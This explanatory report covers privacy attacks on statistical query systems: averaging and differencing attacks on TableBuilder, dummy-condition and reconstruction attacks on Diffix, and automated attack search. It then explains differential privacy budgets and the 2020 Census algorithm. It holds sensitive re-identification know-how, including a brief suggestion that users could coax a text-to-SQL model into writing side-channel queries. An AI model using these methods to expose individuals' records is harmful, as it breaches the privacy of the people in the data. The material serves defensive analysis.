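Rinott, O'Keefe and colleagues had pointed out this weakness in theory in *Confidentiality and Differential Privacy in the Dissemination of Frequency Tables*. Creţu and colleagues then tested an attack on a simplified copy of TableBuilder, the ABS's online tool for census tables. The attack correctly inferred a random yes/no fact 76–78% of the time on two sets of US census data and 57% of the time on a smaller insurance dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. It did worse than in the example partly because TableBuilder reports small counts as zero, which blocked some of the questions.

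### Averaging without repeating a question

Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, found a way to average out TableBuilder's noise without knowing anything about anyone in the data. Suppose a user wants the exact population of a suburb whose residents fall into 12 age groups. The user splits the age groups into two sets, asks how many people are in each, and adds the answers. There are 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 ways to make the split. All of them give the same true total, but each set contains different people and so has its own noise.

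With noise from −2 to 2, each sum is typically off by 2. The average of 200 sums is typically off by 0.14, and rounding that average gives the exact total 99.96% of the time. A user can find a count that TableBuilder has hidden because it is small by working out the total for several categories with and without the hidden one, then subtracting.

Asghar and Kaafar tested this on artificial data through an interface built on the ABS's algorithm. The column they attacked had 107 possible values, six with counts of 1 to 4, which the system hid. With 400 questions per value, or about 43,000 in all, they recovered every count exactly. With 100 questions per value, they recovered 104 of the 107. The attack needed more questions when the noise was wider, but it still worked. On data from the 1994 US census files, with noise from −5 to 5, they recovered 93% of the counts with 500 questions each.

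Keeping the size of the noise secret doesn't help much, because a user can ask for the number of men, the number of women and the total, and see how much the total differs from the sum of the first two. Asghar and Kaafar could identify noise of up to ±5 with 95% probability after 200 such requests.

The ABS accepted that the attack applied to TableBuilder and told Asghar and Kaafar that it would cap the number of questions per user, give unregistered guests only highly aggregated data, and check its usage logs. These measures make the attack harder, but a cap has to be very low to stop it, and several users can pool their answers. The logs may not reveal the attack, since questions about men and women in different age groups are common in ordinary research. Asghar and Kaafar showed that the noise has to grow with the square root of the number of questions, so a system that answers a hundred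 times as many questions needs ten times the noise. For ethical reasons, they did not attack the real census data, so their results concern the algorithm and not any actual resident.

### Diffix, which accepts SQL

Diffix resembles text-to-SQL more than a table builder does, because analysts send it queries in SQL and may send as many as they like. For each condition in a query, such as "age = 47", it adds two random amounts to the answer, called static and dynamic noise. *Diffix-Birch* (2018), its designers' account of one version, explains that static noise depends on the condition and defends against averaging, while dynamic noise also depends on the people selected and defends against differencing. Diffix also withholds very small counts.

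*When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) describes a way round the noise using dummy conditions, which change a query's text but not the people it selects. An example is "age is not 15" in a database of adults. The attacker asks ten pairs of questions, each pair with different dummy conditions. The two questions in a pair differ only in whether they exclude the target. If the target is not in the group, both questions select the same people, and most of the noise cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other, so the ten differences are nearly equal. If the target is in the group, the differences vary widely. The attacker can therefore tell whether the target is in the group from how much the differences vary, without using the counts themselves.

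Gadotti and colleagues tested this attack on 1,000 people from each of four datasets, using their own copy of Diffix and assuming the attacker already knew six to 40 facts about each target. For people it judged vulnerable, the attack got a secret yes/no fact right 91–97% of the time, using a median of 304 questions per person. A version limited to 32 questions covered 55% of people and was right for 92% of them. The attack worked just as well on one dataset after the team replaced the secret facts with random ones, so it was reading individual records rather than guessing from general patterns.

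Aircloak, the company that sold Diffix, acknowledged an earlier form of the attack but replied that real datasets rarely met its requirements. Gadotti and colleagues then developed the version with dummy conditions, which includes a test of whether the attack is likely to work on a given person.

Aircloak also invited attacks, offering prizes of up to $5,000, and Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim used the contest to run a reconstruction attack on the real product, Diffix. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* describes their attack on loan records from a Czech bank. They needed counts for random groups of clients, but Diffix adds more noise for every condition in a question, and describing a random group normally takes many conditions. So they used a single condition based on arithmetic on the client number, for example multiplying it by a prime, raising the result to a power, and including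 the client if a certain digit was even. With 3,500 questions and noise of typical size 4, they recovered the status of every loan in each of four groups of 73 to 142 clients.

Aircloak reported that two teams succeeded in the contest and that it had fixed both weaknesses, partly by restricting the query language. *Diffix Elm* (2022) describes a later, simpler design and still lists a reconstruction attack that works if the data include a text column with enough random characters, such as a randomly assigned identifier. A government could leave such a column out of a statistical copy of its database.

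### Finding attacks automatically

All these attacks took experts time to devise. Creţu and colleagues wrote a program, QuerySnout, that finds attacks by trial and error. It starts with 100 random sets of 100 questions and tries them on practice data protected by a copy of the target system. It trains a simple statistical model to guess a secret fact from the answers. It then keeps the sets that best reveal the fact, makes small changes to them and tries again, for up to 200 rounds. The team chose targets who were unique in the data and assumed the attacker knew five facts about each. The table gives the range of accuracy across three datasets. Random guessing would score 50%.

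| System copied | Best earlier attack | QuerySnout with similar data | QuerySnout knowing all but the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffix | 73.0–76.9% | 77.8–80.1% | 88.3–91.6% |
| TableBuilder | 56.9–78.1% | 84.5–85.5% | 96.6–98.8% |

The last column is a worst case, since nobody outside the government would know everything else in a national database. The attacker in the middle columns is more realistic, and is right only around 80% of the time. But limiting the number of questions did little to protect people. With ten questions instead of 100, QuerySnout was still right 69% of the time against Diffix on one dataset.

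*QueryCheetah* (2024) made the search 18 times faster and found weaknesses in parts of Diffix's query language that nobody had attacked before, as well as ways around defences that Aircloak had added after earlier attacks. Operators can use such programs to test their systems before opening them to the public. Attackers can use them too, and Creţu and colleagues have published their code.

### What rewording changes

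With text-to-SQL, users don't need to reword a question, because the model may write different SQL for the same question on different days. This may weaken the noise, depending on whether the new query selects the same people.

| Change in the query | People selected | Noise tied to people only | Noise tied partly to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding "age under 130" | Same | Same | New |
| Writing "aged 40 to 49" as a range of birth dates for the same day | Same | Same | New |
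| Using postal addresses instead of home addresses | Slightly different | New | New |
| Counting claimants today instead of on the first of the month | Slightly different | New | New |

The cell-key method handles the first two changes well. Every phrasing that selects the same people produces the same answer, so a user can't average out the noise. Diffix's noise depends partly on the text of each condition, so rewording can produce new noise. Software could try to delete redundant conditions, but Gadotti and colleagues warn that this can itself reveal information. For example, if the system always drops "age is not 15", the user learns that nobody in the data is 15.

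Accidental changes in which people the model selects are mostly a nuisance. In the formula σ/√*k*, *k* is now the number of different groups selected, however many times the user asks. If the model switches between five definitions of "claimant", averaging reduces the typical noise only from 1.41 to 0.63. The true counts for the five definitions also differ, so the average may not be correct for any of them. Users are more likely to notice that the answers are inconsistent than to work out a true count.

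A user who knows exactly how the groups differ can remove much more of the noise. Suppose the user knows eight people in the district who claim disability benefit. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to leave some, all or none of them out of the count, and each produces a different group with its own noise. The user can add the number of people left out back to each answer and average the 256 results. That average is typically within 0.09 of the true count.

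Comparing two answers, as in the vet example, takes even less effort. Table builders limit these comparisons by making users choose from menus of categories, but text-to-SQL lets users ask about any group they can describe. An operator could restrict the model to the same menus. Rewording would then matter much less, although a user who can combine categories freely could still use Asghar and Kaafar's splits.

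### Has any agency tried it?

There appears to be no public example of a statistics agency putting a language model in front of a system that adds noise to live counts from person-level records. Existing chatbots mostly help people use statistics that agencies have already released. *AI Chatbot* (America's DataHub, 2026) describes a US pilot that returns estimates from public federal data. *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar tool from the International Monetary Fund. In Singapore, an assistant called SANDRA helps users find datasets in the national statistics office's Table Builder, according to its supplier, PebbleRoad. Rewording a question to these tools may bring up the wrong table but can't draw new noise, so these projects provide little evidence about the risk.

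The parts for a riskier system already exist. Harris's *Real-time tabulation and perturbation of census results* explains that Cantabular can count census records and add the noise while the user waits. A May 2026 conference talk, *Responsible AI in Official Statistics with Cantabular*, discussed using language models to access official statistics and warned that they can lose statistical context and handle numbers unreliably. ONS's *Cell Key Perturbation in Python* describes free software that builds a table and adds cell-key noise through an SQL query, without first loading the raw records onto the analyst's computer. A developer could connect a text-to-SQL model to this software. The noise would then protect against reworded questions, but not against comparisons between carefully chosen groups.

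## What does differential privacy guarantee, and how fast is its budget spent?

The noise in TableBuilder and Diffix failed because nothing limited how much a set of noisy answers could reveal together. Differential privacy sets such a limit. It is a mathematical condition on a system's answers, and several kinds of noise can satisfy it. Each answer uses part of a privacy budget, the total privacy loss the system allows. When the budget runs out, the system has to stop computing new answers from the data.

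### The definition

Take two databases, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one includes the 47-year-old vet's data and the other does not. A system *M* that adds random noise could return the same answer from either database, but with different probabilities. The system is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible answers,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

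The condition must also hold with *D* and *D′* swapped, and whichever person is missing. With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7.

Suppose a user knows the benefit status of everyone in the district except the vet, so the true number of claimants must be 312 if she claims and 311 if she does not. The system adds whole-number noise with ε = 1. Any answer of 312 or more is then 2.7 times as likely if she claims as if she does not, and the reverse is true of any answer of 311 or less. A user who thought the chances were even will be 73% sure that she claims after an answer of 312 or more, and 27% sure after a lower one. The table shows how far a suspicion could rise at other values of ε.

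| ε | Odds can grow by a factor of | A 50% suspicion can reach | A 1% suspicion can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

These are upper limits, and they hold no matter what else the user knows. They apply to a fact that affects the answers in only one of its two states, such as whether she claims a benefit. If both states can affect the answers, as with which of two postcodes she lives in, the limit can rise to 2ε.

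There is no agreed safe value of ε. In draft guidelines for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Near and Darais (2023) call ε of 1 or less a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. They add that many real systems have used values between 1 and 20, and that values near 20 do not always protect people. NIST finalised the guidelines in March 2025 as *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), and says its changes made the draft's language more precise.

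A common looser version of the definition adds a small number δ to the right-hand side:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

δ is roughly the probability that someone's privacy loss exceeds ε. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) warns that people often misinterpret δ. Even with a δ of 10⁻⁵, a system could publish the complete records of 3,400 random people out of 340 million and still satisfy the definition. Near and Darais therefore advise designers to avoid this version of differential privacy where they can, and to use δ mainly for comparing guarantees that rule out such failures.

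### What the guarantee leaves out

The definition of differential privacy quantifies the deletion test, so it does not prevent inferences that would work without the person's record, such as the insurer's guess about the former miner.

The protection also weakens for people whose data are correlated. If five members of a household all have the same infection, an attacker can learn about the household from their combined effect on the answers. The limit for the group is 5ε, so with ε = 1 the odds can grow by a factor of up to 148, instead of 2.7 for one person.

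The limit covers only the answers that the system protects. It does not protect against a hacker who copies the raw database or an official who can open files directly. If a ministry also publishes exact counts from the same records, noise added elsewhere does not reduce the risk from those counts, as Near and Darais point out.

Users who can write their own queries may be able to extract information without relying on the noisy answer. Near and Darais describe a query that runs slowly only if a certain person is in the data, and another that causes a divide-by-zero error only in that case. With text-to-SQL, a user could try to get the model to write such a query.

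In free text, it can be hard to say whose data a record is. A caseworker's note about a child, for example, may also describe the mother, a neighbour and a teacher. Near and Darais warn that this can make a meaningful guarantee difficult or impossible to define.

### How much noise an answer needs

The noise depends on the query's sensitivity, written Δ, which is the most that one person's data can change the true answer. Adding or removing one resident changes a count of residents by at most 1, so the count's sensitivity is 1.

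**Laplace noise** has a distribution that peaks at zero and falls away at the same rate on both sides. Its scale, which is also the average size of the error, is

*b* = Δ/ε.

Each step of 1 away from the peak divides the probability by e^(1/*b*). Removing the vet moves the peak by at most 1, so with *b* = 1/ε it changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε. For a single count with ε = 1, the average error is 1, and 95% of answers are within 3 of the truth.

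**Gaussian noise** follows the familiar bell curve. Its tails fall away too fast to meet the strict definition, because the odds for a very unlikely answer can change by more than any fixed factor. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, measure its cost with a different quantity, ρ. For noise with standard deviation σ,

ρ = Δ²/(2σ²).

One very high earner could change the total of a town's salaries by millions, so the system needs to limit each salary before adding them up. If it top-codes salaries at $200,000, the sensitivity is $200,000, and with ε = 1 the average error in the total is also $200,000. That is $2 per worker in a city with 100,000 workers, but almost $17,000 per worker in a college with 12.

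Near and Darais note that a count needs the same amount of noise whether the true answer is 20 or 20 million, so the relative error is largest for small groups.

### Anything done to a protected answer is free

Once the system has added the noise, nobody can weaken the guarantee by processing the answer further. Bun and Steinke prove this **post-processing** rule for ρ, and it also holds for ε. Users can round an answer, combine it with others, run attack software on it or have a language model put it into a sentence without using any of the budget. Attacks on Diffix improved over the years, but under differential privacy, better software cannot get an attacker past the limit that ε sets.

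The rule applies only if the later steps make no new use of the private data. A model that receives only a noisy count can phrase it in any way without adding to the privacy loss. If the model has also read the vet's file, its sentence may reveal the file's contents.

Post-processing can still make the statistics less accurate. Suppose an office adds Laplace noise of scale 10 to the counts for 1,000 villages that have no claimants, then changes every negative result to zero to make the table look sensible. The errors no longer cancel, and the villages now appear to have about 5,000 claimants in total.

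### Working out the budget

The simplest rule is to add up the ε values of separate answers, so ten answers at ε = 0.1 use a total ε of 1. If a government sets a total ε of 1 and splits it evenly over 1,000 counts, each count gets ε = 0.001 and Laplace noise with scale 1,000.

The ρ values of separate answers also add up, but the noise grows much more slowly. One person's data can move each of 1,000 counts by 1. Laplace noise has to cover the sum of those moves, which is 1,000. Gaussian noise has to cover only the straight-line distance, as in Pythagoras's theorem, which is √1,000 or about 32. With a total ρ of 0.5 split evenly over *k* counts, the noise on each has standard deviation

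σ = √*k*.

| Counts answered | Laplace scale, total ε = 1 | Gaussian standard deviation, total ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 200,000 | 200,000 | 447 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The two columns do not offer equal protection. By Bun and Steinke's formulas, any system with ε = 1 also has ρ of at most 0.5, but a system with ρ = 0.5 may only guarantee

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)),

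which is about 5.3 when δ is 10⁻⁵. To bring that down to 1, the total ρ would have to be about 0.02, and the Gaussian noise would be about five times as large. For 1,000 counts it would be 155, which is still far better than Laplace noise of scale 1,000.

The choice of δ also affects how strong a guarantee appears. In an example from Near and Darais, the same guarantee of ρ = 0.1 converts to ε = 1.45 with one choice of δ and ε = 4.39 with another. They recommend publishing ρ so that others can do the conversion themselves.

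The row for 200,000 counts matches the number of questions an attacker needs to reconstruct the data on a town of 100,000 people by asking about specially chosen groups. That attack is guaranteed to work only when the errors are well below √100,000, or about 316. The noise of 447 is above that level, and it grows with the square root of the number of questions, so asking more does not help the attacker.

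Noise of 447 would change a national count of 10 million disability benefit claimants by less than one part in 20,000. In a village of 40 people with six claimants, the reported count could easily be −300 or 500. To keep the typical error for the village to three people, the system could answer only nine questions that cover the village's residents, including national questions.

The budget can run out quickly. If each count has noise of 10, a total ρ of 0.5 allows 100 counts. Agents sent 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site in one day, an average of more than two a second. At that rate, they would use up the 100 counts in about 43 seconds.

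This arithmetic assumes that the same person could affect every answer. A question about one village uses none of the budget of people who live elsewhere, so a table that counts claimants in every village in the country uses no more of anyone's budget than a single count. Ten such tables, planned in advance, would have noise of only about 3 on each figure. Statistics offices can plan this way, as the US Census Bureau did when it set a fixed budget for the 2020 Census, but the operators of a system that accepts any question can't know in advance which tables users will want.

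### One person, many rows

In a merged database, one person can often change a count by much more than 1. A patient might have 60 rows in the prescription table, so removing her changes the number of rows by 60. If the system adds only enough noise to hide one row, users can't tell whether she collected a particular prescription, but they may be able to tell that she uses a drug heavily.

Near and Darais illustrate this with a coffee stand where one customer bought 610 of the 632 lattes sold in October. They advise protecting all of a person's data together by default, and consider this choice more important than ε in many ways.

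Joining tables multiplies a person's rows. If a woman has 20 prescriptions and 15 wage payments, a query that joins the two tables on identity number produces 20 × 15 = 300 rows for her. Joining her ten letters from the tax office as well produces 3,000. Counting distinct people instead of rows brings the sensitivity back to 1.

That solution fails when one person's data affect rows about other people. If a ministry asks how many disabled tenants have a landlord over 60, removing one such landlord with 400 disabled tenants changes the count by 400, even though each tenant counts only once. *Recursive Mechanism* (2013) points out that with unrestricted joins, one person's effect has no upper limit, so no fixed amount of noise is enough.

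The system therefore has to cap each person's contribution. It might count at most ten prescriptions per patient, which limits the sensitivity to 10. A lower cap requires less noise but leaves out more prescriptions, which makes the answer too small.

For example, suppose a district has 950 patients with five prescriptions each and 50 patients with 60 each, or 7,750 prescriptions in total. A cap of 60 leaves the total unchanged, while a cap of ten reduces it by 2,500 to 5,250. If the question gets the whole budget of ε = 1, the average error from the noise is 60 with the higher cap and 10 with the lower one, so the higher cap is much better because it avoids the undercount of 2,500. If the question gets a hundredth of the budget, the average errors from the noise are 6,000 and 1,000, and the lower cap is better. But the lower cap leaves out most of the prescriptions of the 50 sickest patients,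 who may be the people the ministry most needs to know about.

Setting the cap at the largest contribution in the data would reveal that contribution. If the cap were 412, anyone who knew this would learn that some patient had 412 prescriptions. *DP-S4S* (2026) describes a system that calculates noisy totals under several caps, subtracts an allowance for error from each so that they are almost certainly too low, and uses the largest result. *Computing Local Sensitivities of Counting Queries with Joins* (2020) instead describes removing records whose effect on the answer exceeds a limit, but the system has to choose that limit privately too. When several correct SQL queries could answer a question, *PIMENTO* (2026) proposes choosing one with low sensitivity.

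Software can enforce these caps. *DPSQL+* (Matsumoto, Takakura and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that sits between the user and the database. An administrator names the column that identifies each person. The tool rejects queries that would return individual rows, checks the remaining budget, limits how many rows each person contributes, and adds Gaussian noise. It supports joins, unlike one of the two older tools in the paper's tests.

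The list of groups in an answer can reveal private information. If a user asks for the number of patients with each diagnosis, an ordinary database lists only diagnoses that somebody has, so a rare disease in the list reveals that at least one patient has it. DPSQL+ reports a group only if both its true count and its noisy count are large enough. In tests at ε = 0.1, this rule removed groups from a query on joined tables, and the team had to leave that query out of the results.

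The tool depends on correct identity numbers. If a merged database splits one woman's records between two numbers, the tool treats her as two people, and her privacy loss can reach 2ε, or 4ρ.

### Whose budget is it?

A government could give each user of the system a separate budget, which works if users never share answers. If ten officials with a budget of ε = 1 each pool their answers, their budgets add up to ε = 10, and a 50% suspicion about someone could rise to 99.995%. *Cookie Monster* (2024) proves a version of this addition rule for a system that measures advertising. On a public website, one person could get the same effect by opening ten accounts.

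A shared budget prevents this but leaves each user with very little. If 10,000 officials ask one question each under a total ρ of 0.5, each answer has noise of 100. A single heavy user, or an agent acting for one, could also use up the whole budget before anyone else asked a question.

*DProvDB* (2023) combines the two approaches, with one limit for each analyst and another for all analysts together. It assumes that the law forbids analysts to share answers, but is also designed to keep the privacy loss small if they do.

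*Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which colluding users must learn no more than the largest of their individual budgets allows. For a single question, the system can create a noisy answer for the user with the largest budget, then add more noise to that answer for everyone else. The other answers are post-processed versions of the first, so combining them with it reveals nothing more. Each new question still uses some of the budget, so the method reduces the privacy loss from answering the same question for many users but does not allow unlimited questions.

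### When the budget runs out

Near and Darais call refusing new questions potentially "extremely problematic." A health ministry might spend the budget on routine questions in spring and have nothing left when an epidemic starts in autumn. It could hold some back for emergencies, but it would have to guess how much. A refusal reveals nothing about residents as long as the amount the system deducts from the budget for each question depends on the question's noise and sensitivity limit, not on its answer.

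The alternative is to renew the budget, perhaps every year. Kostopoulou, Tholoniat and colleagues (2023) report in *Turbo* that the database tools Chorus and Tumult Analytics stop when the budget runs out, while a LinkedIn system for audience statistics resets it. They describe resetting the budget as sacrificing privacy.

How much privacy people lose when the budget is renewed each year depends on the data. A new budget is easier to justify for this year's wages, because last year's answers reveal only part of what someone earns now. But a genetic disease or an old abortion stays in a person's record for life. With a yearly ε of 1, the total for such a fact reaches 10 after ten years and 80 over an 80-year lifetime, at which point the guarantee provides no meaningful protection.

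An operator can also reset the budget by accident. Matsumoto and colleagues warn that DPSQL+ keeps its record of spending only while the program is running, so restarting it gives every user a full budget again unless the operator has stored the record elsewhere.

### Getting more answers from the same budget

The simplest way to save privacy budget is to store answers and reuse them. The post-processing rule lets the system return an earlier noisy answer to anyone who asks the same question, without using more of the budget. With text-to-SQL, however, the system may not recognise a reworded question as a repeat, and will then use more budget on a new answer. If the database changes daily, the system also has to choose between returning an old answer and using more budget on a new one.

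*Cache Me If You Can* (2022) also uses past answers to related questions. If the system has already counted male and female claimants, it can add the two answers to get a total, though their errors also combine. *ReBound* (2026) applies the idea to questions that ask for a list, such as which districts have more than 500 claimants. When the remaining budget is too small for the accuracy the user wants, the system suggests the smallest reduction in accuracy that fits the budget.

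**Privacy filters** let the system choose how much privacy loss to allow for each question as it goes along. The standard rules for adding up privacy losses assume that the loss from every question is fixed in advance. But an agent chooses each question after reading the last answer, and may want a precise figure for one and a rough figure for the next. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced filters, which stop the system before it exceeds a fixed total loss, and odometers, which keep a running total without a preset limit.

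A filter lets users divide the budget as they like without making it larger, and its limit on total privacy loss is little or no worse than the limit under fixed rules. According to *DDUO* (2021), a filter that adds up the losses gives the same limit as the standard rule, while the early filters for more efficient accounting were slightly worse than the fixed rules. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) then produced filters that essentially match those rules.

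The **sparse vector technique** saves much more privacy budget when most answers fall below a threshold of interest. Suppose a ministry wants to know which of 5,000 drugs had more than 500 patients end up in hospital. The system adds noise to the threshold of 500, then adds separate noise to each drug's count in turn and compares the two. If the noisy count is lower, the system reports only "below" and moves on. If it is higher, the system reports "above", uses some of the privacy budget for that result, and adds fresh noise to the threshold before continuing. If three drugs are reported "above", the ministry uses budget for three results instead of 5,000. *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020) says that ignoring the below-threshold answers comes "(essentially) for free".

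The ministry learns only which drugs are above the threshold, and has to spend more of the privacy budget to get the actual counts. The noise may also put a drug with 510 cases on the wrong side of the threshold. If most of the drugs exceed the threshold, the technique saves no budget.

The sparse vector technique is easy to get wrong. Researchers had claimed that one version stayed private however many results it reported, but *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* (2015) showed that it did not. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) gives a computer-checked proof of a correct version, but the proof does not cover questions that depend on earlier answers, which agents normally ask.

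**Private multiplicative weights** builds an approximate copy of the population and answers from that copy whenever it is accurate enough. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, and the system tracks only whether each is over 60 and whether each claims a benefit. It starts by assuming that 250 people belong to each of the four combinations. A user asks how many people over 60 claim the benefit, and the answer from the copy is 250. The system checks this against the real data using the sparse vector technique and finds that it is too far off. It then spends some of the privacy budget on a noisy answer from the real data, say 400, and returns that instead.

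The system then corrects the copy. It might multiply the number of older claimants by 1.5 and rescale everything to 1,000 people, which gives 333 older claimants and 222 people in each of the other groups. After enough corrections, the copy answers most questions accurately and the system rarely has to use more of the privacy budget. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), this method can answer exponentially more questions than adding Laplace noise can.

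Its running time grows with the number of possible kinds of record. Fifty yes/no columns allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, and a merged database would have far more columns than that. *Private Multiplicative Weights Beyond Linear Queries* (2014) explains that no method can avoid this for arbitrary questions, although faster methods exist for special types of question, such as counts of people within an age range.

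The method can also waste budget while the copy is still inaccurate. Kostopoulou and colleagues found that it did worse in practice than storing past answers, because each failed check can use three times as much budget as answering the question directly. Their system, Turbo, spends budget on direct answers while the copy is inaccurate and uses those answers to improve it. On Covid and bicycle-hire data, it used the budget 1.7 to 15.9 times as efficiently as the best alternative. They ran those tests with a total ε of 10, although they write that people often regard values above 1 as meaningless.

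Even a well-trained copy is accurate only relative to the whole population. In a country of 340 million people, an error of 0.1 per cent is 340,000 people, so a copy that accurate could still have no useful information about a village of 40.

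## How did added noise affect the accuracy of the 2020 Census?

The US Census Bureau protected the 2020 Census with differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures. This replaced data swapping, which had failed to protect the 2010 tables when the Bureau attacked them itself. The Bureau kept state populations exact, and in tests the noise changed county populations by about two people on average. The noise made figures for single blocks much less reliable and led to a court dispute over voting districts.

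### From the nation down to the block

The Bureau added the noise with a program called the TopDown algorithm. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes how the program produced the redistricting data, the tables states use to draw voting districts. These tables sort residents by age (under 18 or not), ethnicity (Hispanic or not), 63 combinations of races and eight types of housing, which makes 2,016 categories. About 5.9 million census blocks could have had residents in 2020, so the algorithm had to produce 11.9 billion counts, most of them zero.

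The simplest method would be to add noise to each block's count and sum the blocks to get totals for larger areas, but the errors would accumulate. With ρ = 0.5, each block's population could have noise of typical size 1. The national total would contain 5.9 million separate errors and would typically be off by √5,900,000, or about 2,400. If the Bureau instead split the same budget equally between six levels of geography and added noise to a separate count at each level, the typical noise would be √6, or about 2.4, for both a block and the nation.

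TopDown uses the second approach.

1. **Measure every level.** The software counts the people in the nation and in each state, county, tract, block group and block. At each level it counts them in several ways, such as in total, by race and by all 2,016 kinds, and adds whole-number Gaussian noise to every count.
2. **Adjust the national counts.** It looks for 2,016 national counts that are as close as possible to the noisy ones, contain no negative numbers and agree with the figures that the Bureau keeps exact. It then rounds them to whole numbers.
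3. **Work downwards.** It does the same for the states, whose counts must add up to the national ones, and then for the counties within each state, and so on down to the blocks. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) explains that the finished counts at each level become constraints on the next.
4. **Write out records.** It turns the block counts into a file with one artificial record per person, and the Bureau makes its tables from that file.

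The Bureau needs this adjustment because its existing table-making software reads records of people, and a file can't contain −3 records or half a record.

The Bureau added no noise to each state's total population, the number of homes on each block, or the number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and student halls, on each block. State totals determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives, and the Constitution requires an "actual Enumeration" for that purpose. The privacy accounting excludes whatever these exact figures reveal.

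### How the Bureau divided the budget

The redistricting data had a total privacy-loss budget of ρ = 2.63, with 2.56 for data on people and 0.07 for data on homes. The Bureau announced this as ε = 19.61, including 17.14 for people. It added separate ε values for people and homes, which slightly overstates the total privacy loss. Converting the whole ρ at once gives an ε of about 18.2 when δ is 10⁻¹⁰.

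Because the total population is public, the Bureau's guarantee compares databases in which one person's answers differ, instead of databases with and without that person. Changing someone's answers can lower one count by 1 and raise another by 1, so the sensitivity is √2. A count that receives a share *s* of the budget for people therefore has noise with standard deviation

σ = 1/√(2.56 × *s*).

Counties received 10.9% of that budget, and 76% of the county share went to total populations, so *s* is about 0.083 and σ is about 2.2. The table gives the same calculation for the other levels, along with the average errors Abowd and colleagues found when they ran the final settings on the 2010 responses.

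| Level | Share of budget | Typical noise in total population | Average error after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5% | none | 0 |
| State | 35.1% | none | 0 |
| County | 10.9% | 2.2 | 1.75 |
| Tract | 16.8% | 2.5 | 1.94 |
| Block group | 30.6% | 1.8 | 16.0 |
| Block | 4.0% | 89 | 4.85 |

Most of the states' share of the privacy-loss budget went to separate counts of American Indian and Alaska Native areas and of the rest of each state, not to state totals, which are exact. These areas often cross county lines, so without separate counts the software would have had to add up many small, noisy counts to get their totals.

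Added noise can cause larger errors in areas without counts of their own, such as ordinary block groups. The Bureau used the block-group share of its privacy-loss budget on specially drawn groups that follow town boundaries more closely. Ordinary block groups often have to be assembled from smaller areas, and the errors in those areas add up, so the average error for ordinary block groups is eight times that for the much larger tracts.

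The noise in a block's total population count was larger than the population of the average inhabited block, which is about 50. The Census Bureau then adjusted the counts so that none were negative and the blocks in each block group added up to its accurately measured total. These constraints reduced the error to about five people per block.

The Bureau chose the shares by experiment. In places with 500 or more people, it wanted the largest racial or ethnic group's percentage of the population to be within five percentage points of the true figure at least 95% of the time. Staff raised the budget level by level until the results met this target, which took about five months. They used 2010 data because tuning the system on the 2020 responses would have leaked information about those responses.

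A test version in April 2021 gave census blocks about half of the privacy-loss budget for data on people, where a larger budget means less noise. Demographers who track county and town populations wanted more accuracy at higher geographic levels, and the final version cut the blocks' share to 4% while more than doubling the total budget. The final version met the accuracy target for racial data even in places with 200 to 249 people.

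### Too weak and too costly at once

An ε of 17.14 allows the odds that a suspicion is correct to grow by a factor of about 28 million, so a one-in-a-million guess about someone's race could in principle become 97% certain. It is hard to call the 2020 protection strong on the formal guarantee alone.

The limit assumes an attacker who knows nearly everything else. A person's race affects counts at every level, but to use the county count an attacker would have to know the race of almost everyone else in the county, because uncertainty about those people hides the one person's effect. The limit is also much tighter for some facts. If an attacker knows which of the Bureau's special block groups someone lives in and wants to know which block, only the block-level counts help. Those counts used a ρ of about 0.1, which converts to an ε of 3.2, so the odds can grow by a factor of at most 24.

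In the Bureau's own tests, however, its reconstruction attack did only about as well as random guessing against the 2020 noise, even for the most exposed people. This is good evidence that the noise stops that attack, but a better attack might still succeed, and the formal limit is too loose to rule that out. The budget also covered only the redistricting tables, and later tables on ages and households added to the privacy loss.

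The demographer Steven Ruggles, a critic of the method, told the news service The Center Square that the Census Bureau had added so little noise that the 2020 data were "virtually unaffected". He called the threat used to justify the noise "laughably exaggerated". Other critics thought the noise would distort voting districts. Both complaints can be partly right, because the Bureau accepted a weaker privacy guarantee to make the data for large areas more accurate, but the data for the smallest areas still had substantial errors.

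### Errors from the noise and errors from the adjustment

The noise is as likely to raise a count as to lower it, but the adjustment introduces a bias. Suppose a block group has 100 residents, with 60 on one block, 40 on another and none on a third. For simplicity, suppose only the empty block receives noise, either +6 or −6. The software finds the closest non-negative numbers that add up to 100.

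| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True population | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Measured with +6 | 60 | 40 | 6 |
| Published | 58 | 38 | 4 |
| Measured with −6 | 60 | 40 | −6 |
| Published | 60 | 40 | 0 |

On average across the two cases, the empty block gains two people and the others lose one each. Although the noise averages zero, the published counts are on average too high for emptier blocks and too low for fuller ones.

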